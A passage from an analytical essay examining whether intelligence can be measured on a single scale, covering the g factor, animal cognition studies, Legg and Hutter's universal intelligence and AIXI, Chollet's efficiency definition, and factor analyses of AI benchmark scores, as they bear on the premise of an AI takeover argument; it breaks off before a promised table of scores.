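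Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, revived the idea of sampling and were more specific about which processes tests share. In this theory, all cognitive tests draw on one pool of general processes, while only tests of the same kind also share specialised ones (Burgoyne 2022). Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, say the general processes are several forms of executive attention, which controls what a person concentrates on. For example, mental arithmetic and a spatial puzzle both require concentration, but only arithmetic requires knowledge of numbers. The general processes would explain why all the scores correlate, and the specialised ones would explain the clusters. Kovacs and Conway simulated test scores without any single general ability and again found that a model with g at the top fitted the data.

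### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Very different mechanisms can produce the same correlations in a single round of testing, so those correlations can't settle the dispute. Following people over time is more informative. If mutualism is right, people with larger vocabularies should later improve more at reasoning, and good reasoners should gain more vocabulary. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* reports both effects in a sample of 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Mutualism fitted the changes better than either a g-factor model or investment theory, in which fluid reasoning builds up knowledge. This is some of the best evidence for mutualism, but it covers only two abilities, and something else, such as good schooling, might have helped both.

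Training experiments could rule out more of the competing explanations. If abilities help one another grow, improving a child's vocabulary should eventually improve other skills. If process overlap theory is right, training attention should help with many kinds of test, and learning new words should help with only a few. If g is a single cause, practice on one test should do little for the others unless it changes that cause. The results so far are hard to interpret. Burkart and colleagues report that training working memory sometimes raises measures of general intelligence, but that some methods don't work and that the gains may only reflect better strategies.

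The psychologist David Geary looked for the single cause in biology and proposed energy production in cells. *Déjà vu All Over Again* replies that this might matter in extreme cases, such as rare mitochondrial diseases, but would not explain differences among healthy people who are not elderly. Repeated failures of this kind count against a single cause, though not decisively, because there may be a cause that nobody has thought to test. The theories are also partly compatible, and all of these mechanisms may contribute.

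### What an IQ score measures

To produce IQ scores, test publishers give a test to a large sample of people in each age group. They rank the results and match each rank to a point on a bell curve centred on 100. Someone who beats about 84% of her age group gets 115, and someone who beats about 98% gets 130.

Suppose an IQ of 100 takes 22 correct answers, 115 takes 30 and 130 takes 36. The first 15-point step then takes eight more correct answers, and the second takes six. The publisher sets these steps equal in IQ points, but the procedure doesn't test whether intelligence is a quantity, which was Michell's complaint. A typical ten-year-old and a typical thirty-year-old both score 100, although the adult can solve far harder problems. If everyone improved by the same amount and the publisher drew up new norms, nobody's IQ would change.

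The g factor is also a statistic about differences among people. It explains 40% of the variance, but this does not mean that 40% of anyone's intelligence is general. If everyone had the same abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and no g to extract, but people could still reason as well as they do now.

Kovacs and Conway (2019) therefore treat IQ as an index of specific abilities, not a measure of one underlying ability. Similarly, a cost-of-living index summarises the prices of food, rent and fuel but does not cause them. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) argue in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* that if mutualism is right, g is also an index with no causal role.

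Burkart and colleagues note that g predicts school achievement and job performance better than specific abilities alone, so it may be a good enough index for ranking people. But its usefulness as an index doesn't show that there is one thing that would improve every ability if a person or a machine had more of it.

### General ability in other species

Burkart and colleagues reviewed two kinds of animal studies. In one, researchers give many members of one species several tests and look for g, as psychologists do with people. In the other, researchers compare species, and Burkart and colleagues call a general factor in those comparisons G.

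The evidence for g is strongest in mice. Researchers typically test them on mazes, smells and learned fear, and g usually explains 30% to 40% of the variation in their scores. Mice with higher g also do better on tests of selective attention and reasoning. Matzel and colleagues took 21 additional measurements of 43 mice and found that neither fear nor physical condition explained their g.

Results from chimpanzees conflict. Herrmann and colleagues found no g in 106 chimpanzees, but they also found none in 105 two-year-old children given the same tasks, so the tests or the analysis may have been responsible. Samples of this size can also easily miss a real factor. Hopkins and colleagues gave 99 chimpanzees a similar set of tasks and did find g.

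Comparisons between primate species look more consistent. Deaner and colleagues combined results from nine kinds of experiment on 24 groups of primates, and a single factor correctly predicted 85% of the species rankings. Reader and colleagues found that one factor explained 65% of the variance across 62 species in innovation, social learning, tool use, foraging for hidden food and deception. In both studies, G correlated with brain size. But Amici and colleagues found neither g nor G when they analysed the scores of 99 individual animals from seven species on 17 tasks. Burkart and colleagues suggest that noise in individual scores, or the specialisations of particular species, may have hidden a general factor.

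Percentages like these also depend on which species researchers include. The large differences in ability in a sample that runs from lemurs to great apes make a general factor look stronger than it would among close relatives. A pattern between species may also not hold within them. For example, if three species averaged 20, 50 and 80 on both memory and reasoning, the two abilities would correlate strongly in the pooled data, even if the animals with better memories reasoned slightly worse within each species.

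Arden and Zietsch (2017) make a broader objection in the title of their commentary on the review, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. They also question how the review uses g and G, the ranking of species by cognitive ability, and the meaning of "general intelligence". Part of this problem had already been recognised in the review. Species might differ in how many separate, specialised skills they have accumulated, and the species with the most would then do best overall without having any general ability. Burkart and colleagues argue, reasonably but indirectly, that this is unlikely because G correlates with brain size and self-control, whereas even complex specialised skills may need little brain tissue.

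Another commentary, *"Birdbrains" should not be ignored in studying the evolution of g* (2017), objects that the review relies too heavily on mammals. Birds are a useful test because their line of descent separated from ours some 300 million years ago. The review does report correlations between innovation, tool use and learning across bird species. Within species, the samples are tiny. Shaw and colleagues found a factor that explained 34% of the variance, but their sample was only 16 New Zealand robins.

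On balance, there is fairly good evidence that some primate species outperform others across a wide range of tasks. This counts against Kevin Kelly's claim that there is no scientific basis for ranking animals, but it doesn't provide a way to rank two of his examples, the parrot and the octopus. Specialists like the squirrel, another of his examples, are also exceptions, because natural selection can give a species an excellent memory for stored food without making it better at anything else.

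### Carrying the pattern over to machines

Correlations between performance on different tasks can disappear even within a species whose members have general ability. Burkart and colleagues point out that animals raised in different conditions may become expert at different tasks, so doing well on one no longer predicts doing well on another. They think the same would probably happen in a small sample of people from very different cultures. The human evidence comes mostly from people with fairly similar upbringings.

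AI systems are built differently from people and learn differently, so whether their abilities correlate depends partly on why human abilities do. If human abilities correlate because they help one another develop, there is no reason to expect the same pattern in a program trained for a single task. If they correlate because every test draws on the same limited attention and working memory, a computer with plenty of memory might avoid that limit and have quite different ones. If they correlate because of a single cause such as brain size, the size of an artificial network might be a counterpart, but the resemblance alone would not show that a larger network is better at everything. The abilities of AI systems could also correlate for a reason that doesn't apply to people, such as training on largely the same enormous collection of text.

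## Can intelligence be defined as one number for any agent?

IQ and the g factor only describe differences among people. Several researchers have tried to define intelligence without mentioning humans, so that a person, a dog and a program could all be scored on the same scale. If one of these definitions worked, it would supply the scale that the takeover argument seems to need.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

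The most ambitious attempt comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took a range of experts' informal definitions and boiled them down to one idea: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote the idea as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summing over every environment μ in *E*.

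- π is the agent. It can be anything that chooses an action in response to what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. At each turn it sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *E* is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of them.
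- *K*(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a fixed "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program.
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it, so simple environments count most.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, a number between 0 and 1.

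Infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite, so some must count more than others. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. For example, most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but its fifth value is 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, and Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward the same preference for simplicity.

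For simple agents the measure gives sensible results. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it does well in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all the others. A basic program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards scores higher. That program fails at a game that gives a reward whenever the player's action differs from the previous one, so a program that also stores its last two actions scores higher again. Legg and Hutter did not know where a human would rank. Much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, and they wondered whether people might score no better than some learning algorithms.

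They could not test this directly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. The definition can still be sound, since we can define something exactly and measure it roughly. The choice of reference machine is a deeper problem.

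### Two agents and three environments

Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, P and Q. The numbers are invented, and real programs would be far longer.

| Environment | Reward for P | Reward for Q | Program length on machine 1 | Program length on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzle | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Maze | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Bargaining game | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 bits | 1 bit |

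On machine 1, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. P scores 0.45 + 0.125 + 0.025 = 0.6, and Q scores 0.15 + 0.125 + 0.1125 = 0.3875, so P is more intelligent. On machine 2, the weights of the puzzle and the bargaining game change places. P's score falls to 0.3375 and Q's rises to 0.6125, so Q is more intelligent, although neither agent has changed.

A well-known theorem limits how much the choice of reference machine matters, but the limit can be too loose to preserve a ranking. Any reference machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so changing machines changes every program length by at most a fixed number of bits. In the example that number is 2, which can change a weight by a factor of four, and this was enough to reverse the ranking. With a translation program of 100 bits, a weight could change by a factor of about 10³⁰.

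Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple.

### Leike and Hutter's result

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed how bad the problem can get. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined in 2000. AIXI starts by assigning a probability to every computable environment, with higher probabilities for simpler ones. It updates these probabilities as it observes the world, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure if AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine.

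If AIXI and the measure use different reference machines, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. For example, an environment could give no reward to any agent that starts with the action AIXI chooses first, and full reward to any agent that starts with a different one. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. Under that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

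The other way is to leave the measure alone and give AIXI a bad starting belief. For any rule of behaviour that a program could follow, such as "do nothing", Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine on which AIXI starts out strongly convinced that departing from the rule will bring zero reward for ever. AIXI therefore keeps to the rule unless following it already looks almost worthless, and while it keeps to the rule it never finds out that the belief is false. If the rule predicts only every third digit of a sequence correctly, AIXI can go on getting a third of the digits right, while tossing a coin would get half.

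*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another starting belief that stops AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, from acting at all. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that deliberate exploration helps, because an agent that sometimes tries forbidden actions can discover its mistake. Exploration improves the agent but doesn't settle which weights to use when scoring it. For any rule that a program could follow, including "do nothing", some choice of machine gives that rule a score as close as we like to the maximum.

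Leike and Hutter chose these machines to cause trouble and call them unnatural. A "natural" machine might give reasonable rankings, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of naturalness. One obvious proposal is to require that the machine and a standard machine can each imitate the other with a short translation program, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter still think AIXI may serve as a gold standard for AI, but only as a theory of intelligence relative to a chosen machine.

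Dominance needs no weights, but Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. Wherever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice for ever and punishes the second's. This holds even for Einstein and a toddler, or for AIXI and a program that does nothing. We can say that one agent dominates another only if we leave out most environments, as Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does with the phrase "domains of interest".

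### Weights from the actual world

Most of these troublesome environments have nothing to do with the world we live in. An evaluator could therefore drop the reference machine and put all the weight on the actual world. The sum would then have a single term, the agent's expected reward in that world.

This removes the dependence on a machine, but two other choices remain. The world doesn't come with rewards, so the evaluator has to decide which outcomes count as success. The evaluator also has to fix the agent's starting position, since the same program can achieve much more with money and an internet connection than on an isolated computer. Once both are fixed, the score could be the probability of success. Probability is a ratio scale, so a system with a 40% chance of success is twice as likely to succeed as one with a 20% chance. But the score applies only to an agent with a particular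 goal and starting position, and a different goal could change the ranking. Legg and Hutter included every computable environment to avoid this.

The evaluator could instead weight many real tasks by how often people face them or how much they pay for them. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that without some such list of tasks and weights, the claim that a system is generally intelligent is undefined rather than false. He also proves that very small changes in the weights can make a system no longer count as an AGI.

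How much this second result matters depends on what "small" means. Suppose AGI requires success on 90% of tasks by weight, and a system manages 90.5%. Moving 1% of the weight from tasks it can do to tasks it can't brings it down to 89.5%, so it no longer counts as AGI. Its score has fallen by only one point, so this is only a weak objection to the score itself. Slightly changing every task, for example in its wording, could lower the score much more, because a system that depends on the exact wording could then fail most of the tasks.

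Majumdar also concludes that a system can't reliably certify its own general intelligence, so self-improvement schemes that rely on such a certificate are ill-posed. Engineers improve software without one by testing the new version on a sample of tasks and accepting some risk of error. An AI system that designed its successors could do the same.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees with Legg and Hutter's emphasis on making decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving simpler environments more weight. Even if an agent should try simple hypotheses first, it doesn't follow that an evaluator should care more about simple environments. For example, a surgeon's skill in complicated operations may matter more to us than her skill at noughts and crosses.

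### No free lunch

Some critics think mathematics rules out general intelligence. They cite the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which the computer scientists David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to these theorems, any two optimisation methods do equally well when we average their performance over every possible problem, with equal weight for each.

For example, suppose two programs are given the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and have to guess the third. One always repeats the second digit, and the other always switches. Of the eight possible strings, repeating is right for 000, 100, 011 and 111, and switching is right for the other four. No rule can get more than four right, because each pair of opening digits is followed equally often by 0 and by 1. But if the world contains only 000 and 111, repeating is always right and switching is always wrong.

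So the theorems depend on giving equal weight to worlds without any pattern. Legg and Hutter reply that their measure is exempt because it doesn't weight environments equally. François Chollet, an AI researcher, similarly argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment, so its problems are nothing like a uniform sample. If the theorems did rule out comparisons of intelligence, they would also rule out saying that people are better problem-solvers than worms.

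*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) restates the objection in terms of resources. It argues that Legg and Hutter's ideal is infeasible because a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks can give almost none to each. But the formula doesn't require an equal division. The weights it gives to environments add up to at most 1, so a finite number of environments carries 99% of the total, and an agent could neglect the rest with little effect on its score.

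Leike and Hutter prove that ordinary computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. The agent in their proof uses a stored table of AIXI's choices for a large number of opening moves. That table would be impractically large, so Goldfeder and colleagues may well be right that nobody could build anything close to AIXI. If so, the reason is the amount of computation required, which the no-free-lunch theorems don't address.

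### What would it mean for intelligence to explode?

A scale that ends at 1 seems to leave no room for an intelligence explosion. Hutter addressed this problem in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), where he began by separating intelligence from speed. Consider a society simulated on computers that keep getting faster. If the people and their surroundings sped up together, the inhabitants would notice only that the outside world seemed to slow down, while outsiders would soon find the society too fast to follow. Its speed would have exploded, but nobody in it would have become better at anything.

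Speeding up only the agent gives it more time to think about each observation. Hutter expects this to improve its decisions, but perhaps only up to a limit, since there may be only so much to learn from a given amount of information. Extra computing power also helps only if the agent's method can use it.

He then asked whether intelligence has an upper limit. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, it clearly would, because perfect play is easy to learn and nothing can improve on it. Perfect play exists in chess too, but working it out by searching every line to the end of the game is far beyond any practical computer. Suppose a chess program's intelligence *I* rises steadily towards 1, the value for perfect play. Nothing explodes. Now measure the same program by 1/(1 − *I*):

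| *I* | 1/(1 − *I*) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |

The second number goes to infinity as *I* approaches 1. Both scales rank all programs in the same order, so the order alone doesn't determine whether intelligence has exploded. Hutter finds the first scale more plausible, because a gain of 0.001 seems to him only a tiny increase in intelligence. He gives no proof, and admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous.

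The maximum score of 1 is partly a convention, since Legg and Hutter chose to cap both the rewards and the total weight, and could have capped them at 50. But for any given set of weights there is a best possible agent, and changing the scale can't put anything above it. We don't know how far below it people are. Hutter doubts that humans are close to the top but says he can't rule it out.

Hutter points to races that athletes win by a fraction of a second, and suggests that a tiny lead in Υ could likewise decide which of several near-perfect agents survives or holds power. He calls the analogy weak, but it does show that someone who thinks intelligence is bounded can still fear a decisive advantage, and that a large gap on a scale need not have large effects.

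### Intelligence as efficiency

The measures so far score what an agent achieves, regardless of the resources it needs. Chollet argues that this rewards the wrong thing, because developers can produce skill at any one task by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of the public getting access to it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100.

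Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The measure accounts for *priors* (what the system starts with), *experience* (how much practice it gets) and *generalisation difficulty* (how far the test differs from the practice). If two systems start with the same priors and get the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

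He defines generalisation difficulty in terms of program length. Suppose the shortest program that plays new levels of a game well is 1,000 bits long, and that someone who already had the shortest perfect program for the practice levels would need 200 more bits to produce that program. The difficulty is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2. If the practice program were no help, the difficulty would be 1.

These shortest programs are again impossible to compute in general. Priors and experience are also hard to compare between a person and a machine. A language model has read more text than anyone could in a lifetime, but it had no childhood, and it isn't obvious whether hundreds of millions of years of evolution count as a person's experience or her priors. In practice, Chollet uses a set of puzzles called ARC, meant to require only the basic knowledge that all humans share, such as simple ideas of objects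 and number. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test built from one kind of abstract puzzle may measure only talent for that kind of puzzle.

Chollet's formal definitions still require a choice of weights. They include a function that sets the value of each task, and he calls this function subjective. For human-like intelligence, the evaluator gives no value to tasks irrelevant to human life. He also says that many definitions of intelligence may be valid and that his is meant to be useful for research. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer discussion, doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

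For the takeover argument, it matters more that an inefficient learner can still be very capable. A system that needed 45,000 years of practice for every skill would learn very inefficiently. If its developers could supply that practice, it might still outperform people at everything they do, which would make it superintelligent by Bostrom's definition. Its inefficiency would matter once it met a problem for which nobody could give it practice.

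Yudkowsky, and later Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, also defined intelligence as *optimisation power* divided by the resources used. Optimisation power is the ability to steer the world towards outcomes that the agent prefers. Yudkowsky proposed measuring it by the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's preferences, as the one it achieved. If that fraction is one in 1,024, the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimisation, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

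The number of bits depends on how we list the outcomes, even though this measure looks like a ratio scale. If we describe the 1,023 worse outcomes in twice as much detail, so that there are 2,046 of them, the same achievement comes to about 11 bits. Comparisons between agents also depend on which resource we count. Suppose a computer drawing 1,000 watts achieves 10 bits in one hour, and a person whose brain uses 20 watts achieves 20 bits in four hours. The computer gets 10 bits per hour and the person 5, but per watt-hour the person gets 0.25 bits and the computer 0.01. We have to decide whether time or energy matters more before we can say which is more intelligent, and neither figure reflects that only the person solved the harder problem.

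*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) defines a system's density as the logarithm of the number of independent outputs it can produce, divided by the length of its full description. A multiplication table with 100 entries of about 7 bits has a density of roughly 0.01, while a single logic gate has 0.25. The gate scores higher despite being the less impressive system, but Choi puts less stress on such values than on how density changes as the problems get bigger. A table has to keep growing to cover larger numbers, so its density falls towards zero, whereas the density of a fixed multiplication program rises without limit because the same program handles numbers of any length.

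This is a neat way to distinguish memorising from knowing. It is less useful for ranking systems that know the same thing, because their densities all rise without limit. At any given problem size, the system with the shortest description scores highest, so a simple multiplication program would outscore a human brain. Choi accepts that the measure is always relative to a domain, and thinks this correctly reflects what intelligence is.

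### Are humans general?

In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly disputed LeCun's view that human intelligence isn't general. He wrote on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, means acting well across all computable environments. Hassabis made the weaker claim that the brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data.

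Goldfeder and colleagues answered in their 2026 paper that humans are general in neither sense. Even if a brain with unlimited resources could learn anything, real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say we feel general because we can't see our own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess by human standards, but it isn't especially hard to write a program that plays far better, so they conclude that humans as a species are bad at chess.

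The two sides' claims are mostly compatible, because Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn without limits and his opponents are describing what it can learn with them. They do disagree about what AI researchers should aim for. Goldfeder and colleagues propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks.

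Learning time has a familiar unit, but a system has a separate learning time for each task. Suppose one system learns nine tasks in a day each and a tenth in a year, and another learns each of the ten in a week. The first is faster on nine of the ten tasks, but its average time is about 37 days, compared with 7 for the second. Which system ranks higher again depends on how the evaluator weights the tasks. The definition also covers only useful tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave "useful" for others to define, so the evaluator must also choose which tasks get any weight.

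They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones because resources are limited and training on one task can harm performance on another. They cite AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting protein shapes by concentrating on that problem, and doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry could match it. Kevin Kelly made a similar argument about trade-offs, and the same reply applies here. A generalist could be worse than AlphaFold at predicting protein shapes and still outperform every human.

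Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal is also more ambitious than their scepticism about generality might suggest. A system that can learn to exceed humans at any human task would outperform them at every such task once it had learned them all. That is at least as demanding as Bostrom's "virtually all domains of interest", if those domains are human ones. They think the best route is to combine specialists into larger systems, and a combination that outperformed people at all these tasks would be close to what Bostrom called a collective superintelligence. They object to the word "general", but they don't deny that machines could surpass people at everything people do, which is all that the first step of the takeover argument requires.

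## Do the abilities of AI systems rise together?

Scott Alexander expects AI systems to surpass people in many ways at once, because bigger networks with more training data tend to improve at nearly everything. Researchers can check whether he is right using the scores of AI models, though not those of people. They treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring) as one test, then look for a general factor, as psychologists do with people.

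### One large factor

The first studies disagreed about the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three among 29 language models on 27 tasks. Among 591 models on 12 tests, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call it "achievement" because it looked more like acquired knowledge than fluid reasoning. In the same year, Ruan and colleagues used components of models' benchmark scores to predict their performance on other tasks.

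Studies of newer models mostly find one large factor. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed the 96 entries on a public leaderboard that had results on all 12 tests in July 2026. Some entries were the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.79 on average. The *first principal component*, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among models, accounted for 79.4% of that variation. Only one factor was larger than random data of the same size would produce.

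*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used the same leaderboard, so it is not fully independent evidence. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected published scores and had complete results for 19 models on five well-known tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used a much more varied collection of 39 benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, keeping those created since 2023. Many scores were missing, so it estimated them from the scores of similar models.

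| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance on the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 entries | 12 | 79% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | up to 39 | about half |

In people, g typically explains around 40% of the variation in test scores. Samples of AI models mix old models with new ones and small models with large ones, which strengthens the general factor, just as comparing lemurs with great apes does. The higher figure for AI models therefore doesn't show that they have more general intelligence than people do.

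### Time, size and the choice of tests

Mixing old and new models can make unrelated skills look strongly correlated. Suppose that among models released at the same time, coding and chemistry skills are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. Suppose also that both skills improve over the years at the same rate, which adds a shared variance of 4. Across all the models, the correlation between the two skills is then 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8. If twelve tests all correlated with one another at 0.8, their first component would account for (1 + 11 × 0.8) ÷ 12 of the variance, or about 82%. This is close to Zhu's figure, even though models released together would have no general factor.

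Progress over time doesn't seem to explain everything, though. After Zhu removed the trend with release date from every test, one factor was still larger than expected by chance. In a three-factor version of the analysis, the first factor's share of the variance common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample was too small to measure this fall precisely, and the margin of error ran from a slight rise to a fall of about 33 percentage points. When Krakauer removed a similar trend, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

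Models still differ in size after the trend with date is removed, since companies often release small, cheap models alongside large ones. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) adjusted for size using the scores of openly available models on 19 subtasks from a collection of difficult problems. The average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the part of each score predicted by the model's number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), and the correlations between some pairs of subtasks became slightly negative.

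A correlation of 0.48 is still clearly positive. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, if one of two models of the same size is better at one subtask, it has about a two-in-three chance of being better at another. The chance is about four in five at Zhu's 0.79, so even in the sample with the strongest trend, two models switch order between tests about a fifth of the time.

The number of large factors can also depend on how researchers express the scores. Percentages bunch together near the bottom and top of a test, and a standard conversion spreads them out. When Kearns analysed the raw percentages, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared. After the conversion, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Kearns's preferred model also takes size into account, but the factors split in almost the same way without it, so the conversion seems to be responsible.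 In Zhu's data, a similar conversion had the opposite effect and raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. Neither conversion changes the order of the models on any test, so that order can't settle which scale to use. A finding of "one ability" or "three abilities" therefore depends partly on the choice of scale.

A model's size doesn't affect all its abilities equally. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. They separated a general factor, which affects every question, from a factor specific to each benchmark. The general factor rose reliably with the number of parameters. The factor specific to a benchmark of broad knowledge also rose, but less reliably, and the other five specific factors hardly changed. Larger models still did better on those five benchmarks, mainly because their general factor was higher.

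Models tuned to follow instructions scored higher on the factor specific to the instruction-following test, and lower on the factor specific to a test of loosely structured reasoning, such as working out who committed a murder in a story. Hardy and colleagues suggest that there may be a trade-off between the two, but they compared models that different people had trained in different ways, so they can't be sure that the tuning caused the lower scores.

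The correlations also depend on the choice of tests. If every model passes or fails a benchmark, its scores don't vary and can't correlate with anything, so researchers mostly use tests that models can partly do. Most of these tests involve text or software, and none of Zhu's twelve requires a robot. The leaderboard's only test combining text with images passed Zhu's initial screening, but Zhu left it out of the main analysis because requiring it would have cut the sample from 96 entries to at most 66. Among the kinds of task usually tested, the kind makes little difference. When Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other tasks, the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

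### One ability or many investments?

Whether to remove the effect of progress over time when comparing AI systems depends on the question. Someone choosing between two models on sale this month needs to know how they differ apart from the shared trend. The takeover argument is about what happens as AI improves, so for that argument the shared trend is itself evidence that abilities rise together. The trend doesn't show why they rise or whether they will keep doing so.

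Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why AI abilities rise together. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many abilities and each takes separate work to improve, but developers do all of this work at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

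Shared training data could make the abilities of AI systems look more general than they are. Developers train language models on overlapping collections of internet text, which cover subjects such as law, chemistry and computer code. A model that learns more from such a collection will improve at all of these subjects. A program trained only on Go, such as AlphaGo, doesn't get this benefit and can't take questions about chemistry.

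Epoch AI found a small piece of evidence for the contingent world in the second principal component, which was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at operating a computer and at tasks with many steps, but relatively poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on models that write software by working through many steps, and this apparently did not make them exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers the heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though developers might spend the money even if such training also improved other abilities.

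Krakauer argues that specialisation is increasing beneath the general factor. After he removed the general component from the five tests, seven of the ten correlations between them turned negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. But removing the component produces negative correlations by itself. The component weighted the five tests nearly equally, so each model's leftover scores have to add up to roughly zero, and a model that scores above expectation on one test must score below it on others. If the leftover scores also vary equally across the tests, the average correlation has to be −0.25, whatever the models are like.

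Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with writing short programs (0.53), which suggests two loose groups of abilities. Krakauer also reports that on four tests the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The 64% figure comes from only four models, which can differ along at most three components, so the first would account for at least a third of the variance even if the tests had nothing in common.

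The difference between the two worlds matters most for abilities that nobody is trying to improve. In a deep world, a company that trained its model to write better software would also make it better at strategy and lying, whether it wanted to or not. In a contingent world, those abilities could lag far behind. Epoch AI proposes testing this by checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark follow the general component. The results would be hard to interpret because outsiders don't know what the developers trained for. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84 out of 1 at transcribing printed sheet music for string quartets, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.19. The gain could come from a general improvement or from training on sheet music.

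### Where the order reverses

An AI system's abilities can be quite uneven, or "jagged", even when there is a large general factor. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recounts a 2023 field experiment in which help from AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. The experiment described this pattern as a "jagged technological frontier".

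Current models are still stronger in some abilities than in others. The scores below are percentages from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model.

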